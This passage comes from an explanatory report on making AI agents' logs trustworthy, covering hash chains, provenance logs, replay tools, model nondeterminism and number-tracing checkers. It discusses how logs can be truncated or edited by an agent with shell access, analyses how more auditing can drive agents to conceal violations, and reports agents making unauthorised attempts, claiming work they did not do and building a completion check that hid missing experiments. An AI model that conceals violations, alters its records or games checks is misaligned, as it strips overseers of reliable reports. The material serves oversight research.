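| 1 | Downloaded `payments.csv`, with seven failures | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Requested refunds and got a server error | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3 | Downloaded `payments-2.csv`, with forty failures | b209 | 4fd3 |

Someone now changes "got a server error" in entry 2 to "found no refunds". When the overseer recomputes the hash, the result is 91ac instead of b209, which exposes the change. The forger could replace b209 with 91ac, but entry 3 would still give b209 as the previous hash. Removing entry 2 would cause a similar mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

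A more thorough forger could change entry 2 and recompute everything after it. The new chain would be consistent but end in a different hash, say e650. If each entry also has a signature, the forger needs the private key to do this. Without signatures, only someone who had kept a copy of 4fd3 would notice. Controlled Agency's *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?* likewise says that tampering in general should be visible to anyone who holds a checkpoint of the record.

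Deleting the end of the chain is much easier. If someone removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still have correct hashes and valid signatures. The forger doesn't have to compute anything or steal a key. The overseer sees a valid record of seven failures and no sign of the other forty. The tampering tests Maxwell reports include altered, reordered and replayed entries, but not a log with its last entries missing.

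To detect this, the overseer needs the latest hash from somewhere the forger cannot reach. The client could send it to a separate server after every call. If it sends the hash only once an hour, someone can still remove up to an hour of entries unnoticed. Alternatively, *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* recommends numbering the receipts and ending each run with a signed marker. A log without the marker is then visibly incomplete, although a crashed run would look the same. No chain can reveal a call that was never logged.

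### Watching files change

Agents do much of their work by running commands, and a command's output may not mention the files it changed. A script could overwrite `payments.csv` and print only "done". *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant for scientists that deals with this by watching the project folder.

For every action, K-Dense adds a line to a log that the agent has no tool for writing to. The line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read and wrote, with a hash of each file's contents. If the agent uses a tool that names its file, such as an editor, K-Dense hashes that file. If the agent runs a command, K-Dense compares the folder before and after to find which files changed.

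The log labels each link between an action and a file according to how K-Dense established it. "Observed" means the tool named the file or the comparison clearly tied the change to one command. K-Dense uses "inferred" when two commands finish before it can make a comparison, because it cannot tell which one changed the file. "Declared" means the only evidence for the link is the model's own statement, and K-Dense never upgrades that label. An overseer short of time could check the declared links first.

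K-Dense also marks any step whose record is incomplete. It compares at most 20,000 files at a time, does not hash files larger than 512 megabytes, and keeps only a preview of arguments longer than 4 kilobytes. The last limit could matter for a long database query, because the part K-Dense cut might contain the condition that excluded incomplete payments.

Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their log. It omits software library versions and random seeds, so another scientist may not be able to repeat the analysis from the log alone. In their evaluation of 20 research tasks, K-Dense delivered a description of the software environment every time, but the agent had written those descriptions itself. The log also omits work done on rented remote computers and anything one helper agent passes to another.

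K-Dense also misses some changes to local files. It detects changes by checking each file's size and modification time. If a script changed a payment from 310.50 to 110.50 and then restored the old modification time, K-Dense would not detect the change. It can also miss files that a very quick command writes before the first survey of the folder is complete.

Another weakness is the log's protection. Brueckner and colleagues point out that the agent runs commands with the same permissions as the scientist, so the operating system will not stop it from reading the scientist's saved passwords. The log is a plain-text file in the project folder, so the agent could presumably edit it too. Leaving out a log-writing tool prevents accidents, but an agent with a shell can write to the file in other ways. Running the agent in a container, with the log outside, would give stronger protection.

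### How auditing can encourage concealment

An agent that expects someone to inspect the record may behave better, or it may work harder to hide what it did. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this choice with an economic model. The agent in the model knows how likely an audit is. It decides whether to break a rule, and how much effort to put into hiding the violation, based on what best serves its objective. The company commits to its audit plan in advance and sets the penalty for violations.

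An invented example shows how the result comes about. Obeying the rule is worth 0 to the agent. An audit always catches an open violation, at a penalty of 40. For a cost of 5, the agent can conceal the violation so well that an audit catches it only one time in ten. The value of a concealed violation is then

gain − 5 − (chance of an audit × 0.1 × 40).

| | Audits on 10% of runs | Audits on 20% of runs |
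|---|---|---|
| Agent that gains 5, violating openly | 1 | −3 |
| Agent that gains 5, concealing | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent that gains 10, violating openly | 6 | 2 |
| Agent that gains 10, concealing | 4.6 | 4.2 |

When the company audits 10% of runs, both agents violate the rule openly, and the company catches each 10% of the time. Doubling the audits deters the agent that gains 5. The agent that gains 10 switches to concealment, and the company now catches it only 2% of the time. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents that still violate to conceal more, which can lower the chance of catching them.

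A penalty above 250 would deter the second agent too if the company audited 20% of runs, and a penalty above 5,000 would deter it with audits of only 1%. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the company can make the penalty as large as necessary. If the agent could erase the evidence completely for 5, it would keep the other 5 whatever the penalty. The company would then have to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder.

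According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation in the Hugging Face incident withstood the agents' attempts to alter it. Deterrence failed for other reasons. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would take away only their credit for the task, and many of them were working on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An agent that would get no credit if it stopped has little to lose by making an unauthorised attempt.

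Real agents may not weigh gains and losses as this model assumes. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. However, *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which behaviours that earn more reward become more common during training. Concealed cheating becomes more common relative to open cheating whenever the penalty it avoids exceeds the reward lost by hiding. The monitor may then flag fewer episodes, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. A company that sees fewer violations after stepping up its audits should therefore also check whether its agents have started altering records.

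### Legal duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Connecting Software's *When AI Agents Act, Evidence Matters*, the European Commission has confirmed that the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control. An agent that investigates a company's failed payments would probably not fall within any of the listed areas. Some accounts mistakenly give the date as 2 August 2026, when, according to ComplexDiscovery, duties on transparency and a right to explanation took effect.

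A company could presumably comply with Article 12 by keeping an ordinary log that only it can vouch for. The post *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, which a developer of receipt software published on a Commission website, argues that this misses the purpose of the law, because people will consult these logs mainly in disputes, when they have the least reason to trust the company that kept them. The developer therefore wants outsiders to be able to check each entry with independent software. This is a good argument for stronger records, but it goes beyond the Act's wording, as the developer nearly admits.

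Several developers have proposed common formats for such records as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes chained and signed records that a third party can check with a published key. Each check returns valid, invalid or unverifiable. The draft also states what a record does not prove. Maxwell's receipts can be converted to and from another draft format, AER-1, and Epistemic Guard correctly handled all 58 of AER-1's test cases for incoming receipts. These drafts are not yet standards, and an overseer who receives records from several companies may have to handle several formats.

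### Privacy, cost and wrong outputs

A full record of the payments investigation contains customers' transactions, and a record of an email search contains the emails. xkumakichi's format identifies a call's inputs and outputs without disclosing their contents. That protects customers but prevents re-derivation, because the overseer can't repeat a search with only the file's identifier. A hash can also reveal a file's contents when there are few possibilities. Someone who knows that the file contains only "paid" or "failed" can hash both words and see which one matches.

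A reasonable compromise is to put only hashes in the chain and keep the raw outputs in a separate store with restricted access. The company can then delete a customer's data when it has to without breaking the chain. Once a file is gone, nobody can re-derive an observation that depended on it, so the company needs to keep the files for at least as long as someone might question the report.

Storing text is cheap, but reading it can be very expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at five million tokens each, the transcripts would take up only about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The investigators used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. Searching for one reported number costs almost nothing by comparison,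 if the overseer knows which file to search.

None of these protections can correct a tool that returns the wrong answer. In Basu's tests, 98.7% of the claims in responses that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from the tools. Maxwell warns that a faulty or malicious tool can report a success that never happened, in which case Epistemic Guard will produce a false receipt with a valid signature.

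## Recomputing an observation from the record

An intact record helps the overseer only if they can reliably get from the stored bytes to the number in the report. One text search was enough for the report of seven failed payments. Other observations take more work, and people use words like "rerun" and "replay" for several different ways of checking them. The table uses the failed payments report to show the differences between four of these ways.

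| What the overseer does | If the result matches the report | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Parses the stored output, by counting the failed payments in `payments.csv` | The report agrees with what the payment service returned. | Either the report or the overseer's count is wrong, and reading the file will settle which. |
| Re-executes a computation, by running the agent's counting script on the same file | The script gives that number for that file, though it may be counting the wrong thing. | The script, the file or other software has changed, or the script uses something that varies, such as the clock. |
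| Replays the run, by feeding the stored model and tool responses back into the agent's software | The software takes the same steps when it gets the same responses. The responses may still be wrong. | The software has changed, or it depends on something missing from the record. |
| Asks again, by querying the payment service or having a model recount | The answer is stable, but both answers may contain the same error. | The data may have changed, or the model may have answered differently. The original report could still be right. |

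Only parsing compares the reported number directly with what the tool returned, so the argument's second premise depends mainly on how well parsing works.

### Three ways to miscount seven payments

Suppose the payment service had exported the same 200 payments in a newer format, with the statuses in capitals and a comment at the end of each line:

```
P-0119,2026-11-30,310.50,FAILED,
P-0120,2026-11-30,19.99,PAID,"RETRY OF FAILED PAYMENT P-0097"
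P-0131,2026-11-30,"1,250.00",FAILED,
```

Seven payments still failed, but a search for "FAILED" returns 8 because it also matches the comment on P-0120, a payment that went through. The old search for "failed" returns 0 because `grep` is case-sensitive, and an overseer in a hurry could take that to mean that no payments failed.

A more careful overseer might count only the lines whose fourth field is "FAILED":

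```
awk -F, '$4 == "FAILED"' payments.csv | wc -l
```

The `awk` command returns 6 because it splits each line at every comma, including the one inside "1,250.00", which puts that line's status in the fifth field. A spreadsheet program treats a comma inside quotation marks as part of the value, so filtering the status column there gives the correct answer, 7.

All of these commands are deterministic, and each will return the same wrong answer every time. A deterministic parser is a fixed program that always extracts the same value from the same raw output. To be useful as evidence, it also has to be inspectable, so that someone can tell which value it extracts and when it would go wrong. This short Python program does better:

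```
import csv, sys
failed = total = 0
for row in csv.reader(open("payments.csv", newline="")):
    if len(row) != 5 or row[3] not in ("PAID", "FAILED"):
        sys.exit(f"unexpected line: {row}")
    total += 1
    failed += row[3] == "FAILED"
print(failed, "of", total)
```

The program requires each line to have five fields and a status of PAID or FAILED. If a line breaks either rule, the program stops and prints the line. With the old format, it would have stopped at the first payment instead of returning 0. It would also stop if the payment service introduced a new status such as PENDING, and someone would then have to decide whether a pending payment counts as a failure.

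Guessing at unexpected input can distort results without anyone noticing. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed agents that handled simulated data problems and had to choose between fixing the data, escalating the problem to a person and quarantining the record. If the parser couldn't find a valid choice in an agent's answer, it recorded "quarantine", so the logs don't show which quarantines the agents chose and which the parser filled in.

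The parser also needs a fixed rounding rule. If five of the 200 payments had failed, the failure rate would be 2.5%. Python's `round` function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while a spreadsheet turns it into 3. An overseer who gets 3% when the report has 2% could waste time looking for a missing payment. Reporting "5 of 200" avoids the problem.

The record should also include the version of the parser that produced a value, since a later version might handle the same file differently. Storing the parser's hash is an easy way to identify the version.

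### When the agent writes the parser

Agents often write their own parsers, because every payment service and test program has its own format. An agent that misunderstands the format will write a script with the same mistake. If the script wrongly counts every line containing "FAILED", it will return 8 both when the agent runs it and when the overseer does. By rerunning it, the overseer would catch an agent that misreported the output, but not the mistake in the script.

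The overseer could read the script or write a separate parser, but there are quicker checks. The script can print each line it counted, with the line number, so that the overseer can find it in the file. Looking up eight lines would soon expose the payment marked PAID. This check doesn't reveal failed payments the script missed, so the overseer should also search the lines it left out for "FAILED". That search would find P-0131 if the script had missed it by splitting the line at the wrong comma.

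Another quick check is to copy the file, change one payment from PAID to FAILED, and run the script on the copy. The count should go up by one. A script that just prints a number the agent typed in will fail this test. A script written to deceive could pass it, for instance by recognising the original file and giving a false count only for that file. When a lot depends on the number, the overseer should use a parser the agent didn't write.

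For outputs that come up often, an engineer can review a parser once and use it for every run. The agent could write the first draft, provided that someone else reviews it and the agent can't change it afterwards. The parser would then be closer to an ordinary tool, because the overseer would be trusting the review.

### When a model reads the source

Some sources have no format that a short program can rely on. A table in a scientific paper may have merged headings and footnotes, so an agent usually has its language model read the table directly. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) measured how often such readings are wrong.

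ProReviewer is an agent that reviews scientific papers. As it reads, it writes claims, questions and notes in a log. Every strength and weakness in its final review must cite entries in that log, and the software rejects any point that cites a nonexistent entry. Two expert reviewers checked 120 points from 30 of its reviews and the 172 log entries those points cited.

| What the reviewers checked | Share that passed |
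|---|---|
| The review point follows from the log entries it cites | 98.3% of 120 points |
| The log entry accurately reflects the paper | 87.2% of 172 entries |
| The point follows from its entries, and all of them are accurate | 84.2% of 120 points |

ProReviewer almost always used its notes correctly, but about one note in eight misrepresented the paper. An overseer who checked the review only against the log would have missed most of the errors.

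In one case, a paper's table listed 0.5336 for a method's 70% setting and 0.5251 for its 90% setting. The log listed 0.5251 for the 70% setting. A review point cited this entry as evidence that the method did better than a baseline, which scored 0.7023 (lower is better). That conclusion holds with either number, so the reviewers judged the point supported even though the entry was wrong.

Searching the paper for "0.5251" would not have exposed this error, because the number appears in a different row. The overseer has to find the row for the 70% setting and read across. If the table is available as a data file, a parser can do this. Otherwise the overseer has to look at the table, and should take particular care if it is complicated. Fang and colleagues found that 60% of the table misreadings involved merged or multi-level column headings.

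Other faulty entries added explanations that were not in the papers. One paper reported that removing most of a model's components reduced the computation by only 38%. ProReviewer logged an explanation involving the model's attention layers as the paper's own, but the cited passage doesn't contain it. A parser could confirm the 38% figure but not the explanation.

In a separate test, the researchers gave ProReviewer papers with deliberately planted errors, including altered results. They examined 50 altered results that it had missed. In about half of these cases, ProReviewer hadn't compared the altered value with the relevant table or figure.

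The main version of ProReviewer uses a small model with 8 billion parameters, and today's strongest models probably misread fewer tables. But any model's notes can hide a misreading in the same way, and so can the output of tools that contain models, such as transcription software. An overseer can search a transcript to confirm that it contains the words "cancel my order", but has to listen to the recording to check whether the caller said them.

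### Why the same model gives different answers

The overseer could ask the model to read the table again. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the model's output can also vary for reasons unrelated to the table.

A language model generates text one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. Software usually picks one of the likelier tokens at random, but at temperature zero it takes the one with the highest score. Even then, the output can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the order in which computers add numbers.

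Computers round as they calculate because they store only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 1,000 and four 4s.

- If the computer starts with the 1,000, then 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same thing happens with each of the other 4s, so the total is 1,000.
- If it starts with the 4s, they add up to 16. Then 1,000 + 16 = 1,016, which rounds to 1,020.

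If another token has a score of 1,010, the model will choose that token after the first calculation but not after the second. Real models keep more digits than this, so the order usually matters only when two tokens are almost tied.

The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that an identical batch gives identical results. But users can't control who else sends a request at the same time, so the results look random to them.

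Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when prompted with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two responses differ by one token, the model generates the rest of each from different text, so they can diverge further.

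A small difference in wording can change what an agent does. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a database query that selects "active" customers in one run and "active" or "pending" customers in another. If the payments agent searched for "failed or pending" payments on its second run, it might report 12 instead of seven. Both reports could accurately describe what the database returned.

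Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the routines that do the adding so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out the same, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after adding similar routines to SGLang, a program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, from *LLM-42* (2026), which makes only selected requests deterministic and adds overhead roughly in proportion to their number.

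These methods are available to people who run their own models. Customers of hosted models usually depend on what the provider offers. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting. Shah found that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, repeated its outputs exactly. For other models, Shah's software reports how often the repeated actions match but does not guarantee a match.

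Even a deterministic model would not be a good parser. If it read 0.5251 from the wrong row, it would make the same mistake on every run, and nobody could find the faulty step by reading code, as they could with the `awk` command.

### Replaying a run without asking the model again

Replay software avoids model variation by storing each response the first time and using the stored copy afterwards. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that works this way. ActiveGraph records everything an agent does as a list of events and calculates the agent's current state from that list.

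When the agent calls a model, ActiveGraph computes a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the model's name and the tool definitions, and stores the response under that hash. It stores tool responses under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. During replay, a request with the same hash gets the stored response. If someone has changed even one word of the prompt, the hash will be different and no stored response will match it.

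ActiveGraph offers two ways of dealing with such changes. Permissive replay sends the changed request to the model and records the new answer as part of a new run. This lets a developer see the effect of a new prompt, but it does not give an overseer a reconstruction of the old run. Strict replay runs the agent's software again, compares each new event with the stored one, and stops with an error at the first difference. It can therefore reveal problems that permissive replay misses, such as code that reads the current time directly instead of taking it from the record.

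In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three fictional companies. The run contains 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and anyone can reproduce the same log in under 30 seconds without access to a model. Nakajima describes this determinism as "a property of re-projecting a log that already exists", so a new run with live models could come out differently. If a model misread a company's revenue in the original run, strict replay will reproduce the misreading and report no error.

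*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that provides a separate, limited guarantee for each kind of replay. The October version has five modes.

| Mode | What it does | What the overseer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the stored run and executes nothing | What the record contains |
| Semantic | Scores the stored responses by how similar their text is | How closely the wording matches, which may differ from the meaning |
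| Exact | Checks whether the run had a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call | Whether the run meets the conditions for an exact repeat |
| Mocked | Runs the recorded command again with stored model and tool results | Whether the software still makes the same calls |
| Intervention (experimental) | Runs the command again with some model responses replaced | What the software would have done with other responses |

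NovaFabric's mocked replay stops with an error if the software makes a call that has no stored response or leaves a stored response unused. Without the second condition, software that skipped part of its work would pass. NovaFabric does not claim to reproduce the output of hosted models byte for byte.

The names of the modes can mislead because their meanings changed. In an earlier paper from September, also titled *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili described an exact mode that reran the agent with the same model and data, and a semantic mode that could call a different model and compare the meaning of its answers. By October, neither mode ran anything, so someone who reads that a run "passed exact replay" needs to know which version of NovaFabric produced that result.

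The September paper also tested mocked replay on ten runs in which agents used tools. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished, because NovaFabric didn't yet supply stored tool results and the software called the real tools instead. The tests also exposed a bug. NovaFabric was supposed to report how many tool results it had supplied from storage, but it reported the number of tool calls in the original run, so every replay's count included substitutions that had never happened. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since fixed the bug and added stored results for many tools, but has not repeated the tests.

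Calling real tools during a replay can also do harm. If the payments agent had refunded a customer, a careless replay could issue a second refund. NovaFabric therefore classifies tools by what they can change, and runs those that can send data or money elsewhere only with the operator's explicit permission. Forensic mode has no such risk, and it is enough for an overseer who wants to confirm the seven failed payments, because the file is already in the record.

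### Reaching the same decision by different calls

An overseer who reruns an agent has to decide what to compare. Khatchadourian's data from 2,957 runs includes 50 data problems that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled three times each. The agent's recorded decision was the same all three times for 84% of the problems, but it called the same tools in the same order every time for only 26%.

One of these problems was a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine". In the first, the agent looked up the details, checked how people had fixed similar errors, consulted reference data and then called a tool for alerting a human. In the other two, it consulted the same sources in a different order and never called the alert tool. Someone who compared only the decisions would miss that the agent tried to involve a person in only one run. Even the matching decisions are weak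 evidence of consistency, because "quarantine" was also the parser's default.

Conversely, another model, GPT-OSS 20B, recorded different decisions even when its tool calls looked identical. In three cases from a task involving suspicious transactions, it called the same tools in the same order every time. The analysis compared only tool names, so the arguments might have differed. For example, looking up the wrong customer would count as the same call as looking up the right one.

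Agreement also becomes less likely as the number of runs goes up. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ.

This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so the two groups' agreement rates aren't directly comparable.

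The settings in a log may also be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software never sent a temperature, so the models used the provider's default. An overseer repeating those runs from the logs would have used the wrong setting. Logging the request the software sent would have prevented this error.

### Sources that change

An agent's observations can change even when the model's settings are fixed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing, and they recommend using snapshots or recorded tool outputs.

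A snapshot of a web page should contain what the agent's tool received. This may differ from what the overseer sees in a browser, because many sites show different prices or languages to different visitors, and some fill in parts of the page only after it has loaded. If the agent reports a price of $40 and the live page has $45, the overseer should look for "$40" in the stored page before concluding that the agent invented it. The stored page can't show whether other customers also saw $40.

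Databases can change while the agent is working. Suppose the payments agent counts the failed payments at 10:00 and the total at 10:05, and 12 more payments arrive in between. It might report "seven of 212", although there were only 200 payments when it counted the failures. Both numbers would match their stored outputs. The agent can avoid this problem by taking both numbers from a single export, or by using a database feature that lets several queries read the data as it stood at one moment. If it did neither, the overseer can still notice the gap from the times in the record.

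A physical measurement may be impossible to repeat. If an agent reports that a cold-storage room averaged 4.5°C overnight, a reading taken the next afternoon would be little help in checking that. The record should contain the individual readings with their times, because the overseer can't recompute the average without the readings. If they were 4.4, 4.6, 4.3 and 4.7°C, the overseer can confirm the 4.5°C average in a spreadsheet.

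But if the sensor reads two degrees too low, the room was really at 6.5°C, and the spreadsheet will still return 4.5. The stored readings might not reveal the error. To check for it, the overseer would need the sensor's calibration history or a reading from a second thermometer in the room that night.

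## Tying each claim to the source it came from

Suppose the company with the failed payments asks its agent for a report on May. The agent downloads April's payments as well, for comparison, so the record contains two files:

| File | Payments | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payments-april.csv` | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| `payments-may.csv` | 250 | 19 | 7.6% |

The agent then reports, "Seven payments failed in May, a rate of 3.5%." Both files are true copies of what the payment service returned, and the figures are correct, but they are for April. An overseer who counts the failures in May's file gets 19 and finds the mistake within a minute, but one who searches April's file, perhaps because the agent linked to it, gets 7 and approves the report.

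This error is a misattribution, in which the agent reports a real value under the wrong experiment, metric or run. The argument's third premise, that each claim comes with a correct link to its source, rules it out. The premise is easy to check with two clearly named files, but a research agent may leave thousands of results from dozens of similar runs, which makes it harder to check.

### The path from a sentence to a file

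Provenance is the documented path from a claim back to the run, file and step that produced it. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes such paths using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a sentence. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, such as the client that saves the files.

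The path for the payments report runs backwards from the sentence:

- Writing the report generated the sentence "Seven payments failed in May". The AI agent was responsible for the writing.
- The writing used the number 7, which a count generated.
- The count used `payments-april.csv`.
- A download, for which the client was responsible, generated that file from the payment service's data for April.

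Written out like this, the path has "May" at one end and "April" at the other. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance leads from the chart to figures grouped by region, and from those to a government dataset and a list of regions. The blogger can check each step and see who carried it out.

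A path can be accurate without showing which evidence supports a claim. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. If a script opens both payment files and prints one number, a list of the files it opened won't show which one the number came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence that supports an agent's conclusion from everything that merely influenced it. The survey includes 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests the complete chain.

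### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, each agent had to run experiments and submit a paper with its code and logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 papers against its submitted files four times.

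Only 21 papers passed the integrity check. Of the 114 that failed, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched them. It then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 complete despite the four missing experiments.

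Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, investigated whether the agents had invented numbers or misreported real ones, first by breaking down the judge's verdicts by criterion. The agents' papers failed 52% of the criteria that compared the paper with the code and 38% of those that traced numbers to results, but only 1% of those that checked for hard-coded values. Typically, a paper described something close to what the agent had done, such as 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

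The researchers then took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each by hand.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the thing the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

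Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were present in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had accepted, and after correcting for this the researchers put the share at 81%, or about four in five. Some of the wrong sources were close to the right one, and others had nothing to do with it:

| What the paper reported | Where the number occurs |
|---|---|
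| An accuracy measure of 0.9992 for the new method | The same measure for the baseline method |
| An error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A timing line, where one step took 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than invention, but the count of 47 out of 53 is not enough to show this. In a separate test, they shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually have been labeled "wrong source" as well, although the shifted values stay close to real results and so may match more often than a wild guess would. The individual cases are better evidence. The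 baseline's 0.9992 under the new method's name looks like a mix-up, while the 1.57 could easily be a coincidence.

The agent didn't necessarily invent the six missing numbers. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

### Why searching for the number fails

Searching the agent's files for a reported value catches few unsupported numbers. The search found matches for 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. The files contain so many numbers that most values turn up somewhere, and rounding makes this worse because a reported 0.87 matches everything from 0.865 to 0.875. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting.

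As with the table that ProReviewer misread, an overseer should look for the label first and the number second. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that partly automates this. It uses fixed rules and no language model, and works as follows:

1. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, so it would ignore "seven payments" but check "3.5%".
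2. It notes the words around each number. In a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
3. It collects every number in the agent's result files, along with the words that label it, such as a column heading or file name. It leaves out the agent's code and prose, because a number the agent typed there is not evidence of a result.
4. It finds the candidate sources, which are the entries that round to the reported value. It disregards long lists of raw data.
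5. It scores each candidate by how many words its label shares with the text around the reported number, and keeps the highest score.
6. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583.

The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. If *C* is the set of words around the reported number and *E* is the set of words that label a candidate source, the score is

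|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and the denominator keeps a general label from scoring well just because it contains many words.

In one paper, an agent reported that the "half-chain entropy" of a system rose to 0.8749 bits. A result file listed 0.87487 as `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This entry scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. The configuration setting that matched 0.1000 scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify 0.1000.

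The payments report shows a weakness in these rules. Suppose the agent has saved two results, `april_failure_rate: 0.035` and `may_failure_rate: 0.076`, and writes, "The failure rate in May was 3.5%." The words around the number are "failure", "rate" and "May", and the label on the matching entry consists of "april", "failure" and "rate". They share two words out of four distinct ones, which gives

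2 / (√4 × √3) ≈ 0.58.

This is well above 0.12, and none of the decoys matches either result, so the checker would certify April's rate as May's. The correct month would have scored 1, but the rules score a conflicting month no lower than a missing one. The checker does list the entry it matched, so an overseer who reads that entry will see "april".

### How well the checker works

Excluding settings and extraction errors, the checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of these (92%) were traceable. On papers the researchers set aside until the rules were final, it was correct for 27 of 29 numbers. Most of this accuracy comes from comparing the words. The decoys did not improve accuracy on the labelled numbers, but they cut the share of deliberately shifted values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

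These figures depend on labels that two of the researchers supplied. The two agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, though only after one corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best candidate sources. The table covers 129 labelled numbers that they had not used for tuning, and 94 of them were traceable.

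| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable among these | Share of all traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Of the 211 numbers, 53 were unsupported. Claude accepted 19 of these and the checker accepted seven, but Claude also accepted about twice as many numbers overall. On this sample, a number that Claude accepts is therefore about as likely to be traceable as one the checker certifies. The checker has the usual advantages of a fixed program over a model, and it costs almost nothing to run. An overseer could accept the numbers that both accept and spend the time saved on the rest.

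### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The labelled sample contains unusually many easy cases. Across the papers as a whole, the checker certifies only about 23% of the results and about a third of the traceable ones.

Most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are fine. In the papers set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable, and in the earlier sample 61 of 95 were. Someone who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed:

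- For 13, it found the right source but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and so contained many unrelated words.
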